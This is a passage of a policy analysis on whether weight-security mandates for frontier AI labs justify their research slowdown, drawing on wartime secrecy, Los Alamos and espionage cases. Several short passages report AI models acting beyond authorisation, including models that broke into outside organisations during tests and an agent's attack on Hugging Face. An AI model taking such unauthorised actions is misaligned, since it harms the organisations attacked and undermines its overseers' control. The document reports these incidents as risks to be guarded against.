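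Even when training halts completely, researchers can study earlier results and prepare the next experiments, and some of the chips may be free for other work. But a late run may also delay several projects that depend on it. The research time lost could therefore be less or more than the length of the halt.

### Why the pauses don't give the cost of SL5

OpenAI's 25-day pause can't be converted into a single rate of slowdown, because the percentage depends on the period chosen. The 25 days are about 7% of one year but only 3.4% of two. A pause reduces the lead once, whereas a lasting slowdown reduces it a little more every month.

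In the break-even model, a pause would be a fixed loss, separate from the slowdown s. If the new rules then slowed research by 2%, the total loss over two years would be about 1.3 months. If they slowed it by 15%, the total would be 4.4 months. The pause would be the same length in both cases, so its length can't be used to estimate the slowdown.

In the summer and autumn pauses, OpenAI and Anthropic were also trying to stop their own models from acting outside their authorisation, which is a different danger from theft. Isolated systems, restricted accounts and blocked outgoing traffic help against both, but training a model to respect its limits does nothing to stop a spy who has a copy of the weights. Part of the delay from the pauses therefore came from work that a weight security mandate wouldn't require.

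None of the labs' accounts describes shielded rooms, escorts for most of the research staff or a ban on interactive coding near the weights, which make up much of what SL5 would add. If these are the measures that slow researchers most, the experience of 2026 provides very little evidence about SL5's effect on research speed. Anthropic's spring push was partly aimed at outside attackers, but it didn't involve these measures either.

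The labs were mostly fixing security problems in a hurry. With a few years' notice, they might have built the new systems first and then moved researchers over without stopping their work. A planned change to the same level of security could well slow research less than the pauses did, but a change to SL5, planned or not, could slow it far more.

### Research that speeds up anyway

AI tools were speeding up the labs' work over the same period. Anthropic wrote that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than ever, and faster than its systems could check them. OpenAI cited rapid progress in its internal research as one reason for strengthening its safeguards.

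Such gains can hide a slowdown. If AI tools made a lab 30% faster and security measures then slowed it by 10%, it would still be 17% faster than before. Its staff could truthfully say they had never worked so quickly, even though they would be faster still without the security measures.

AI also changes how much security measures slow research. Claude's help with code reviews made Anthropic's rules less burdensome, and OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon. But as agents do more of the research, rules that restrict them affect more of it. A slowdown measured in 2025 might therefore overstate or understate the effect of the same rules in 2027.

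### What a lab would have to publish

Better AI tools can also raise a team's output, so to measure the effect of security controls, a lab would need to compare teams over the same months. Suppose one team works under new controls and its output rises from 100 to 115 completed experiments a month. A similar team with the same AI tools but the old rules goes from 100 to 125. The first team then completes 8% fewer experiments than it would have without the new controls, even though its output rose.

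OpenAI moved its research jobs to stricter systems one at a time, so it may already have the records for a comparison like this. The comparison would have to account for the order of the moves, because safety work went first and the hardest jobs may have gone last. The number of experiments is also a rough measure, since researchers could respond to slow approvals by running fewer but better experiments. The time a team takes to improve a model by a given amount would be more relevant to the lead.

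The lab would have to list which measures applied to each team and identify whether each one protects weights, protects secrets or restrains models. It should report how long staff waited for approvals and what share of its computing power went to monitoring. Figures from the first, sixth and twelfth months would show whether the delays and the computing power used for monitoring fell as the lab refined its rules and people got used to them.

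An outside assessor would also have to confirm what level of security the lab had reached. A legislator couldn't tell from a 5% slowdown at SL3 how much SL5 would slow research. The assessor should check the slowdown as well, because a lab has reason to report a high figure if it opposes a mandate, or a low one if it wants to look both safe and competitive. The lab could publish percentages and waiting times without revealing what its researchers were working on.

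## What secrecy cost earlier weapons and wartime research

AI labs haven't published measurements of how much security slows their research, but the US government was restricting researchers long before AI. The Manhattan Project, wartime secrecy orders on patents, and a 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos are unusually well documented. None of them provides a slowdown figure that could be used directly in the break-even model, but they help identify which restrictions did damage, and to whom.

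### Compartmentalization in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, relied on compartmentalization. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know for their own tasks and could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

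These rules probably hindered builders and machine operators very little. Goldberg (1995) explains in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves thought the scientists' contributions were crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project. Researchers and engineers make up much more of an AI lab's workforce, so the same rules would hinder a larger share of its work.

The scientists objected strongly. Leo Szilard, a physicist who worked on the nuclear chain reaction, set out his complaints in notes for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the army took over. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, Szilard (1944) wrote that the trouble started in autumn 1940, when officials banned free discussion between groups working on uranium. At Columbia University, he and Enrico Fermi were studying how uranium atoms split, while Harold Urey's group was working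 on separating the rare form that splits most easily. Szilard's group had made the relevant measurements, but nobody realised that the separated uranium would make a small bomb possible, because the two groups had too little contact.

A few British physicists who could discuss both subjects did realise it, and Britain told the US government in mid-1941, so the ban could have delayed this discovery by at most about nine months. The Columbia groups might have missed it for a while even without a ban. Szilard thought the government might never have found out without the British.

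He also complained that physicists in other branches couldn't suggest improvements to the electromagnetic method of separating uranium because nobody gave them the details, though he admitted it was impossible to say what they would have invented. In another case, officials cited secrecy when they refused to let Urey's group discuss a new way of making heavy water, a material used in reactors, with any company except DuPont. The scientists believed the new process would need only a third or a quarter as much coal.

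Narrow questions could also produce bad answers. When someone asked the Chicago laboratory for a safe distance between reactors, its scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions and said ten miles. Szilard wrote that they would have suggested a sensible compromise between safety and cost if they had been working on the whole problem. He blamed the separation between the laboratory's staff and DuPont's, but closed teams within one AI lab could make the same mistake.

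Szilard counted only two losses in months. He said the project lost four months with an unsuitable engineering contractor and five when officials moved an experimental reactor from Chicago to Tennessee. He blamed both on officials who made decisions without listening to the scientists, so the nine months don't measure the delay caused by compartmentalization. He was also partisan and too pessimistic. He gave the large reactors then under construction little better than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, but they made the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb.

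At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, the director J. Robert Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings because he thought difficult problems required open discussion. This openness was an exception for the leading scientists, and it applied only inside the laboratory. An AI lab could copy the arrangement by letting vetted researchers talk freely inside a secure building. That would avoid much of the harm Szilard described, but a spy among them could learn a great deal.

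Groves also looked for spies in the wrong place. In June 1943 security officials recommended ending the surveillance of Szilard, which had found nothing. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Department of Energy history, Groves refused, arguing that "one letter or phone call once in three months" would be enough to pass on vital information. He was right that so little contact could be enough, but the Soviet Union was getting its information from other people.

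### What Soviet spies gained

The historian David Holloway describes the thefts in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In October 1941 a British agent passed Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. The Soviet leaders did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who controlled the intelligence services, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small research project only in September 1942.

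The most valuable information came later from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. He told the Soviets about a problem with plutonium that they couldn't have discovered themselves, because they had no samples, and he described the American plutonium bomb in detail. Soviet scientists were under pressure to work quickly, so they based their first bomb on this design and tested it in August 1949.

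In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, published a paper on how to calculate the amount of material needed for an explosive chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. Two Soviet physicists used it in 1941 to work out that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms. Within about a year of the ban at Columbia, they had reached much the same conclusion that the groups there had missed.

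Holloway argues that the Soviet Union had strong physicists who could have built a bomb without the stolen information, though more slowly. Two popular history sites, Weapons and Warfare and MiGFlug (in *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*), put the time saved at one to two years, and MiGFlug attributes this range to historians in general. Any such figure is rough because it depends on a guess about how fast the Soviet programme would have moved on its own.

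If the range is about right, espionage shortened the American lead by between a fifth and a third. The first American test was in July 1945, 49 months before the first Soviet one. Without the spies, the gap would have been 61 to 73 months.

Materials and factories accounted for much of the rest of the gap. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its uranium. By 1951 its programme involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Problems with plutonium production shut its first production reactor for a year. Soviet scientists found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide in Germany, which reportedly saved a year in building an earlier, experimental reactor. The lower estimate of the time saved by all the spies is also a year.

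Secrecy hampered the Soviet project too. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, couldn't tell most of his colleagues where his information came from. Holloway says they had to redo the work, and that many believed another Soviet group was studying the same problems. A government that stole a lab's methods might also have to hide them from some of the researchers who could use them.

The American physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller disagreed about the value of the hydrogen bomb information that Fuchs had passed to the Soviet Union. In May 1952 Bethe told the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission that it would have been of little use, because American research had since shown every important point of the early programme to be wrong. Teller replied that the Soviet Union might well have got much further than the United States. If Bethe was right, stolen research that is unfinished can contain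 errors that make it less useful to the thief.

The bomb's design resembles an algorithmic secret more than a set of model weights, because a design is useless without materials and factories. A thief who copies weights still needs chips, just as the Soviets still needed uranium, but doesn't have to train the model. The Soviet case may therefore understate how much of a lead the theft of weights could remove.

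Secrecy may also have harmed the Manhattan Project less than it would harm an AI lab. The government paid for everything, and no American competitor stood to gain from a delay. Physicists who disliked compartmentalization couldn't easily take the same work elsewhere during the war, as AI researchers can by joining a rival lab.

### Inventions under secrecy orders

A large statistical study comes closer than participants' complaints to showing how secrecy affected research in general, although it excludes Manhattan Project patents. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) examines the US patent office's secrecy orders in the Second World War. From July 1940 the office could stop an inventor from disclosing an invention and withhold the patent for as long as it thought necessary. Inventors couldn't appeal, and they could be imprisoned for two years for violating an order. The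 office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications filed during the war, and cancelled nearly all of them at once in November 1945.

Gross identified 8,475 of these applications, of which 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. Officials tended to choose the more important inventions, so the two groups weren't equivalent. To study later inventions, he relied mainly on differences in how long the secrecy lasted. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while secrecy for one from 1945 ended within months.

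#### Effects on the inventors

Companies moved away from fields in which they had received many secrecy orders. Suppose two companies had patented in a field before the war, and the patent office made secret 10% of the first company's wartime applications in that field and 60% of the second's. Gross estimates that the second company's chance of patenting in the field in 1946–50 would fall about 14 percentage points further from its pre-war level than the first's. The difference would still be about 12 points in 1956–60.

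The effect came mostly from small companies and from companies without research contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the main wartime research agency. For companies without contracts, the difference in the first five years was about 20 points. Gross found no clear effect for contractors, which had the government as a customer.

Patent records can't show whether these companies invented less or just stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they probably cut or redirected research, because if they had only switched to trade secrets, large companies would have responded more strongly.

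#### Effects on later inventions and sales

Gross measured follow-on invention by counting how often later patents cited the earlier ones. He compared each secret patent with similar patents from the same year. On that basis, among inventors without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Most of the difference came from inventions three or four years later, and the difference then faded. He interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which other inventors picked up the ideas again.

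Contractors' patents showed no such loss, possibly because contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with people the government considered reliable, especially military suppliers. If so, a security mandate could do less harm by letting vetted researchers at different labs exchange methods. But contractors also had government money and a guaranteed customer, and the study can't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of sharing.

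Gross's evidence on sales comes from one company, DuPont, whose product catalogues he searched for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials hadn't reviewed appeared in the catalogues, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly. Products based on the secret inventions may have reached the market a few years late.

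The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view, since new terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in other patents and in books only from 1945. This doesn't show that the orders stopped espionage, because a spy inside a company didn't need to wait for publication.

#### A stronger restriction than a security mandate

Secrecy orders took away inventors' patents and often their sales. Under a mandate to protect model weights, a lab could still use its models internally and sell less capable ones. The leading labs have also largely stopped publishing their best methods, so outsiders already have little chance to build on them. Gross's estimates therefore don't measure how much SL5 would slow a lab. They are more relevant to a lab that can't sell its best model because of an air gap, particularly a small lab without government contracts.

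Gross couldn't establish the effect of secrecy on total invention, even for the wartime economy. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the overall damage may have been limited, but he had no clean comparison group.

### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped nearly all work at the laboratory after a laser accident partly blinded a student and staff reported two classified computer disks missing. The US Government Accountability Office's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes how managers restarted the work in stages.

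| Risk level | Activities | When almost all had resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Low, including office and unclassified computer work | 341 | Mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate, including light laboratory work | 25 | November 2004 |
| High, including work with nuclear materials or classified disks | 18 | February 2005 |

Some critical work continued throughout the shutdown under special supervision, but a few of the most hazardous activities didn't return to normal until May 2005. Reviewers found more than 3,400 safety and security problems, and 430 of them had to be fixed before work could restart. The missing disks had never existed. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, staff might have discovered this quickly if two employees hadn't falsified an inventory sheet.

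#### Two estimates of the cost

The laboratory put the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO found neither figure accurate, because the laboratory hadn't recorded how staff spent their time.

Much of the difference came from how each side counted partly reopened units. GAO gives the example of a unit that has labour costs of $10,000 a day and spends 10% of its time on high-risk work. If only that work was still suspended, the laboratory would count a loss of $1,000 a day, while NNSA would count the full $10,000. NNSA also included far more of the laboratory's support costs.

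The laboratory spent about $2 billion a year, so the two estimates equal roughly three weeks and two months of its spending. They don't directly measure lost research, because some scientists wrote papers or caught up on other projects while they waited, and neither estimate included the cost of later delays.

An AI lab could avoid this dispute by keeping a record of lost time from the start. Reconstructing the records later can be slow and expensive. Los Alamos estimated that correcting employees' time sheets for the last part of 2004 would take 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million.

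#### How the programmes recovered

Managers at the laboratory and NNSA said that almost all programmes had recovered by the end of September 2005. The nuclear weapons programme changed only one major delivery date. The managers had an interest in reporting a good recovery, but GAO also checked schedules and spoke to the Defense Department, the laboratory's largest customer.

The laboratory kept its dates partly by putting urgent tests first and sending staff to work at other sites. It also dropped some less important tests, used up spare time in its schedules and gave scientists less time to analyse results. One warhead's final design review was three months late, but its production date stayed the same. These changes would have made an unexpected test result harder to deal with, although no serious problem had appeared by the time of GAO's report. An AI lab trying to make up for lost weeks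 might similarly cut its safety testing.

Other organisations lost time too. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, couldn't build 300 components because Los Alamos had stopped supplying a part. The demonstration of a process for dismantling plutonium cores started up to 18 months late, at an extra cost of $14 million.

The shutdown resembles the late crackdown that Aschenbrenner feared, but Los Alamos could withstand it more easily than an AI lab could. NNSA agreed to pay almost all of the costs and disputed only $14.3 million. If the laboratory missed an agreed delivery date, it could also negotiate a new one with its customers. An AI lab that loses two months to a shutdown while its rival keeps working will lose some of its lead, even if it finishes its next model on schedule.

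Some of the security changes would suit an AI lab. Los Alamos had already cut its classified disks and drives from more than 80,000 to about 35,000 by moving data to secure networks. During the shutdown it reduced them to 20,000 and put them in 20 central libraries, where specialists counted them every day. A lab could keep fewer copies of its weights and have a small staff look after them, without restricting what its researchers say to one another.

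The shutdown didn't end the security failures. In 2006 a contract employee unlawfully removed classified information from Los Alamos, the latest in a series of incidents over almost a decade, according to GAO's *Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2008). If a legislator ordered a similar pause at an AI lab, the lab would still need regular inspections after work resumed.

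## Whether stolen weights would erase a lead

Soviet spies may have saved Moscow a year or two on its first atomic bomb. Some people in and around the AI industry think foreign spies are already stealing secrets from American labs in a similar way. If they are right, opponents of a mandate are trying to protect a lead that American labs don't have.

### Two claims that the lead is already gone

Edouard Harris is the technology chief of Gladstone AI, which advises US federal agencies and investigated the labs' security in coordination with the State Department. He told The Washington Times in June 2024 that people often refuse to spend time on security because "then the Chinese will catch up". He called this "an illusion", arguing that the United States has no lead to lose because thieves are taking its work "on a routine basis".

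Gladstone's evidence came from insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers. They described colleagues working on laptops in a nearby Starbucks and running experiments without proper supervision. One insider said a lab's security official wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own. Gladstone rightly thought this was poor reasoning, since a spy agency would want to hide what it took. The interviews suggest that theft would be easy and that a lab might not notice it. But Harris named no specific theft, and the State Department said Gladstone's assessment didn't explicitly represent the government's views.

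Three months earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had gone further in a post quoted in Situational Awareness. He compared the labs' security to Swiss cheese and said a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. Offering no evidence beyond how easy theft would be, he said he assumed that China had fully penetrated every American lab and was downloading all their research and code each night.

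Andreessen was also arguing about a different issue, OpenAI's decision to publish less research. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) explains that he was quarrelling with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended that decision. Andreessen was mocking the idea that a private company could keep such secrets when he wrote that the government must nationalise OpenAI, and he then clarified that he didn't want it to intervene at all.

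Andreessen's firm, a16z, later used the same premise, that China is stealing everything, to promote open models and argue that America should stop relying on secrecy. Its *Ben Horowitz* (2026) calls keeping secrets "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals, although an employee's nationality isn't evidence of theft. Harris instead wanted labs to improve their security. The premise therefore supports a mandate only for people who also think better security could stop the theft.

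### Thefts on the public record

The best-documented theft from an American AI developer was of confidential documents, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, copied more than 2,000 pages of them to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China* (2026). They covered Google's AI chips, its networking equipment and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* Ding founded a company in China while still at Google. The company wrote in a document quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* that it needed only to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

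In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, the Justice Department's first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the trade-secret thefts. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

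Ding's uploads continued for about a year, even though the judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. A professional spy could presumably have done better. But the court didn't find that the Chinese state had directed the theft, and the press accounts of the case don't mention anyone using the documents to train a better model.

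Reports of break-ins by outsiders have become more worrying. In February 2026 Google wrote that it had seen no direct attacks by state hacking groups on frontier models. By September its threat analysts reported that state-backed spies and extortion gangs were increasingly targeting private AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Many of the targets were not AI labs. ITmedia's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている* describes a break-in at a healthcare organisation in which thieves took AI research data and the organisation's own models, then demanded a ransom.

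None of these cases involved a state stealing frontier weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no confirmed and public case up to December 2025, and none seems to have become known in the year since.

### How much the silence proves

The lack of a confirmed theft is only partly reassuring, because victims don't reliably notice break-ins. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that accidentally gave them internet access. Two of the three hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them, according to Reuters' *How Claude and Open AI models hacked companies* (2026). OpenAI discovered its own agent's attack on Hugging Face only after it had been contained. A foreign agency would try much harder to stay hidden than these models did, and a lab that found a theft might not disclose it.

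The lack of public reports is weaker evidence against a theft if such thefts rarely become public. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a state has stolen frontier weights at 50%. If such a theft had a 20% chance of becoming public by now, hearing nothing should lower the estimate only to 44%. If it had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to 17%. Experts told RAND that the public almost never hears of the best-resourced attacks, which suggests a chance closer to 20% than to 80%.

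The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against routine theft than against a single theft. If states had stolen frontier weights ten times, and each theft had an independent 20% chance of becoming public, there would be about an 11% chance that all ten stayed secret. Harris didn't say the thieves were taking weights, though, and small leaks of research are much harder to notice.

Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to copy American models by questioning them through fake accounts, which also suggests that they don't already have the weights. But an intelligence agency might have stolen a model and kept it from these companies, just as Soviet officials hid stolen bomb research from most of their own scientists.

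### Running a stolen model

A thief needs chips to use the weights. A 10-terabyte model would fill 100 chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each, and processing requests would take more memory. A major state could almost certainly get a few hundred such chips despite US export controls, which restrict China's access to advanced chips. That would be enough to run a few copies for spying or hacking.

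Selling access to a stolen model would be harder. In *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a quick personal list of reasons someone might steal weights, Banerjee gives the example of Russia, which doesn't have the chips or the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. He makes an exception for a model that the public can't yet buy and that performs better for its price than anything on the market.

Research needs the most computing power. If 100 chips can serve 50 AI agents at once, the 200,000 agents working for the fictional company in *AI 2027* would need 400,000 chips. Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls might triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. At that price, a Chinese lab that stole the weights could run only about 67,000 agents on the same budget, and would have a third as much computing power for the agents' experiments.

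Theft would therefore give China a model as good as America's without giving it an equally large research effort. If China were one month behind after the theft and then worked at half the American lab's speed, it would be seven months behind a year later. Export controls and weight security reinforce each other, because export controls limit how many copies a thief can run and weight security keeps the thief from getting the model at all. The Cipher Brief argues that investment and export controls could preserve or extend the American lead, but only if the United States can protect its breakthroughs.

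### How quickly a stolen model ages

The value of a stolen model falls as other developers catch up with it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If that lag holds, a rival that stole a model on its release day could use it about four months before it could download something as good. If a transfer limit stretched the copying to two months, that advantage would shrink to about two months.

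Unreleased models are worth more to a thief than released ones. The Cipher Brief describes them as the real danger because they are the actual frontier of American AI. If a lab used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a thief who copied it at the start of that period would have it seven months before an open-weight equivalent appeared.

A stolen model is also still useful after better ones arrive. Labs usually hide or summarise the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI* reports that people who copy models by training on their outputs mostly want this reasoning. Someone with the weights can read all of it and train new models on as much as they can afford to generate.

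### When models do the research

Aschenbrenner thought stolen GPT-4 weights would be of little value to China, but that a stolen model capable of doing AI research would be very valuable, because it would speed up China's AI research as well as improve its current capabilities.

Suppose such a model makes an American lab's research five times as fast, while its rival continues at the old speed. In six months the lab does work that would have taken 30 months at the old speed, and the rival does six months' worth, so the lab's lead grows by 24 months. Suppose instead that the rival steals the model but has fewer chips, so it works at half the lab's speed. It then does 15 months' worth of work, and the lead grows by only 15 months. The theft saves the rival nine months of work at the old speed, in addition to whatever it gained by getting a better model.

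Aschenbrenner thought a theft like this would erase any lead. In the example, the American lab still pulls ahead because it has more computing power, so his conclusion depends on China having enough chips. If China built the larger clusters he feared, its research would move faster than the American lab's once it had the model.

This makes the timing of security important. Stealing today's released models might save a rival a few months, while stealing an automated researcher could speed up the rival's research from then on. A law that took full effect only after labs had automated their research would not be fully in force when a theft could do the most damage.

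### Catching up without stealing weights

The strongest reason to doubt the value of weight security is that the lead is already short, even though nobody has shown that a rival stole frontier weights. Epoch puts it at four months, and in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. With a four-month lead, a developer slowed by 10% for two years would lose 2.4 months, and the break-even chance of theft would rise to 80%.

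These lags are uncertain measures of the true lead. Comparisons of published models leave out those that labs use only internally, so the American lead could be longer. The Decoder notes that copied models match American ones only on selected benchmarks, so a rival may look closer in tests than it is in ordinary use. The measured lag also already includes the effect of any secret theft, so it can't show how far behind China would be without theft.

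Aschenbrenner had expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their methods secret. In June 2024 he predicted that they would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. A four-month lag at the end of that period fits equally well with such leaks, with Chinese researchers having found the methods themselves, or with American methods having mattered less than he thought.

#### Distillation

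American officials blame distillation for much of the catching up. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused major Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on a huge scale. The agencies called distillation "the critical core" of the companies' model development in an advisory quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. China's embassy rejected the accusation, and the Chinese foreign ministry attributed the country's AI progress to its own scientific strength.

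The labs had published figures earlier in the year. Anthropic claimed that three Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. ITmedia reports that one campaign against Google's models used over 100 million prompts, spread across thousands of stolen logins and fake accounts. OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026) repeats a news report that the US agencies traced such campaigns by six Chinese companies to at least late 2024.

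The scale of these campaigns shows that the companies found them worthwhile, but the published figures don't measure how many months they saved. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, is more cautious than the agencies. Just Security, a law and policy site, quoted him calling distillation "part of the reason" for the rapid progress of Chinese models. American labs also have an interest in attributing a rival's success to copying.

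Strict weight security would do little to prevent distillation while a lab sells access to its model. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI model theft & state-backed misuse*, notes that distillers use legitimate routes, such as the interfaces for paying customers, and don't need to break into the network. If each of the 16 million exchanges with Claude had produced 1,000 tokens, the campaign would have collected 16 billion tokens. A transfer limit that made stealing a 10-terabyte file take 60 days would let that much text out in about nine hours.

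Labs can look for suspicious accounts to detect distillation attacks. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but a company that buys other people's conversations with a model is much harder to catch. The original users may have done nothing unusual.

An air gap stops rivals from distilling the models behind it, but the lab can't sell those models either. Rivals could still distil the weaker models that the lab went on selling.

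#### Secrets that staff carry

A lab can lose its algorithmic secrets even if it has secured every copy of its weights. Dean estimates that about 1,000 people at a leading American lab have fairly broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory. A rival might hire one of them, or pay an office cleaner $5,000 to steal something useful.

Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but his figures, one kilobyte a month for secrets and two terabytes for weights, differ by a factor of about two billion. The larger gap strengthens his argument, because even an extremely tight transfer limit would let a kilobyte through almost immediately.

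He also assumes that about 0.5% of the relevant American staff are leaking to China, a rate based roughly on the Manhattan Project, and that this share peaks at 1% in 2026. Around 2,000 people would hold valuable secrets by then, so about 20 would be leaking them. Nobody has published evidence of that many leakers at an AI lab, and a rate taken from a wartime weapons project could easily be wrong for a private company.

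Aschenbrenner expected the secrets to be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. He also assumed that better methods reduced the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. At that rate, a 10- to 100-fold gain equals roughly two to four years of improvements. One year of improvements would offset the tripled computing costs that he attributed to export controls.

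He nevertheless thought labs could protect them. Only dozens of people need to know exactly how a particular breakthrough works, and trading firms keep valuable methods secret even though an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour. But following the trading firms' example would require the kind of restrictions that Brundage suspected would be too burdensome.

### What weight security protects

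The routes by which a rival can catch up differ in how much weight security affects them.

| Route | What the rival gains | Effect of strict weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing a released model's weights | Full control of a model that open-weight developers may soon match | Prevents or delays the theft |
| Stealing an unreleased model's weights | A longer head start, and possibly an automated researcher | Prevents or delays the theft |
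| Distilling a model on sale | Some of its abilities | Almost none |
| Recruiting or bribing staff | Methods that improve later models | Little, unless the lab also restricts information |
| Independent research | The rival's own models and methods | None |

Weight security matters most for unreleased models, especially ones that can automate research. Suppose a lab's released model is four months ahead of its rival and its internal model is seven months ahead. If theft would cut either lead to one month, security protects up to three months of lead for the released model and six for the internal one. A 10% slowdown for a year loses 1.2 months of progress, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of theft exceeded 40% for the released model or 20% for the internal one.

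Those thresholds assume that the rest of the lead would last. If staff took the internal model's methods to a rival with enough chips to use them, the rival might close most of the seven-month gap without stealing the weights. The lab would still have kept the finished model from thieves who couldn't build their own, but it would have gained less lead in return for the slowdown than calculated.

Harris's claim therefore needs to be more specific before it can justify a mandate. If "the stuff" being stolen is mostly research, a law that protected only weights would not prevent most of the theft. Such a law could preserve a substantial part of the lead if spies are taking unreleased weights and the required security keeps them out.

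## How labs and US policymakers have used the cost argument

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both think a model able to automate AI research would need SL4 protection, but neither promises to provide it alone. Both want the whole industry to adopt it and give their competitors' behaviour as a reason. The politicians who warn about China have mostly objected more broadly to any rule that might slow AI development.

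### Google DeepMind's "innovation costs"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a security level for each of five dangerous abilities that a model might acquire. The company openly considers how much security would slow research, and in three of the five cases that slowdown is a reason for recommending less security.

| The model's ability | Recommended level | How DeepMind treats the cost |
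|---|---|---|
| Helping people with limited resources to cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Not mentioned, because the likely users are weak thieves |
| Giving substantial help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Probably too high to justify more security, since defenders can adapt |
| Manipulating people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ | Counts against more security, since the harm would come slowly |
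| Substantially speeding up AI development | SL3 | Counts against more security, since the weights are only part of the system |
| Fully automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | SL4 | Accepted, even if it is substantial |

SL2+ is DeepMind's own level. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2.

DeepMind gives no figure for the "substantial innovation costs" and doesn't say which security measures would cause them. It accepts those costs for an automated researcher because a thief with enough computing power could soon use the stolen system to build far more dangerous ones.

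It stops at SL3 one step earlier because it expects the speed-up to come from models working inside a larger research system, which would make the weights alone less useful. This is reasonable if the thief has no such system, but a rival lab that already runs its own research agents could put the stolen model to work much sooner.

The recommendation for cyberattacks looks weaker now than when DeepMind published it in April 2026. DeepMind acknowledged that well-resourced states might want such a model, but recommended a security level meant for other attackers. By September, Google's own threat analysts were reporting that state-backed spies increasingly targeted private AI research. DeepMind does say its actual security may often exceed its recommendations.

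DeepMind's comparison also leaves out the most important benefit in the break-even model, which is protecting the months of lead that a theft would erase. DeepMind weighs the cost of security only against the severe harm that a thief might do. Someone who cares about the American lead could agree with everything DeepMind says about harm and still want more security.

DeepMind writes that SL4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole", and that the security levels it recommends are of limited use to society otherwise. This makes sense for misuse, because a criminal can steal a similar model from the lab with the weakest security. It makes less sense if one lab is well ahead. If only one lab has an automated researcher, thieves can't get a comparable model elsewhere, so securing that lab is useful even if the others don't follow.

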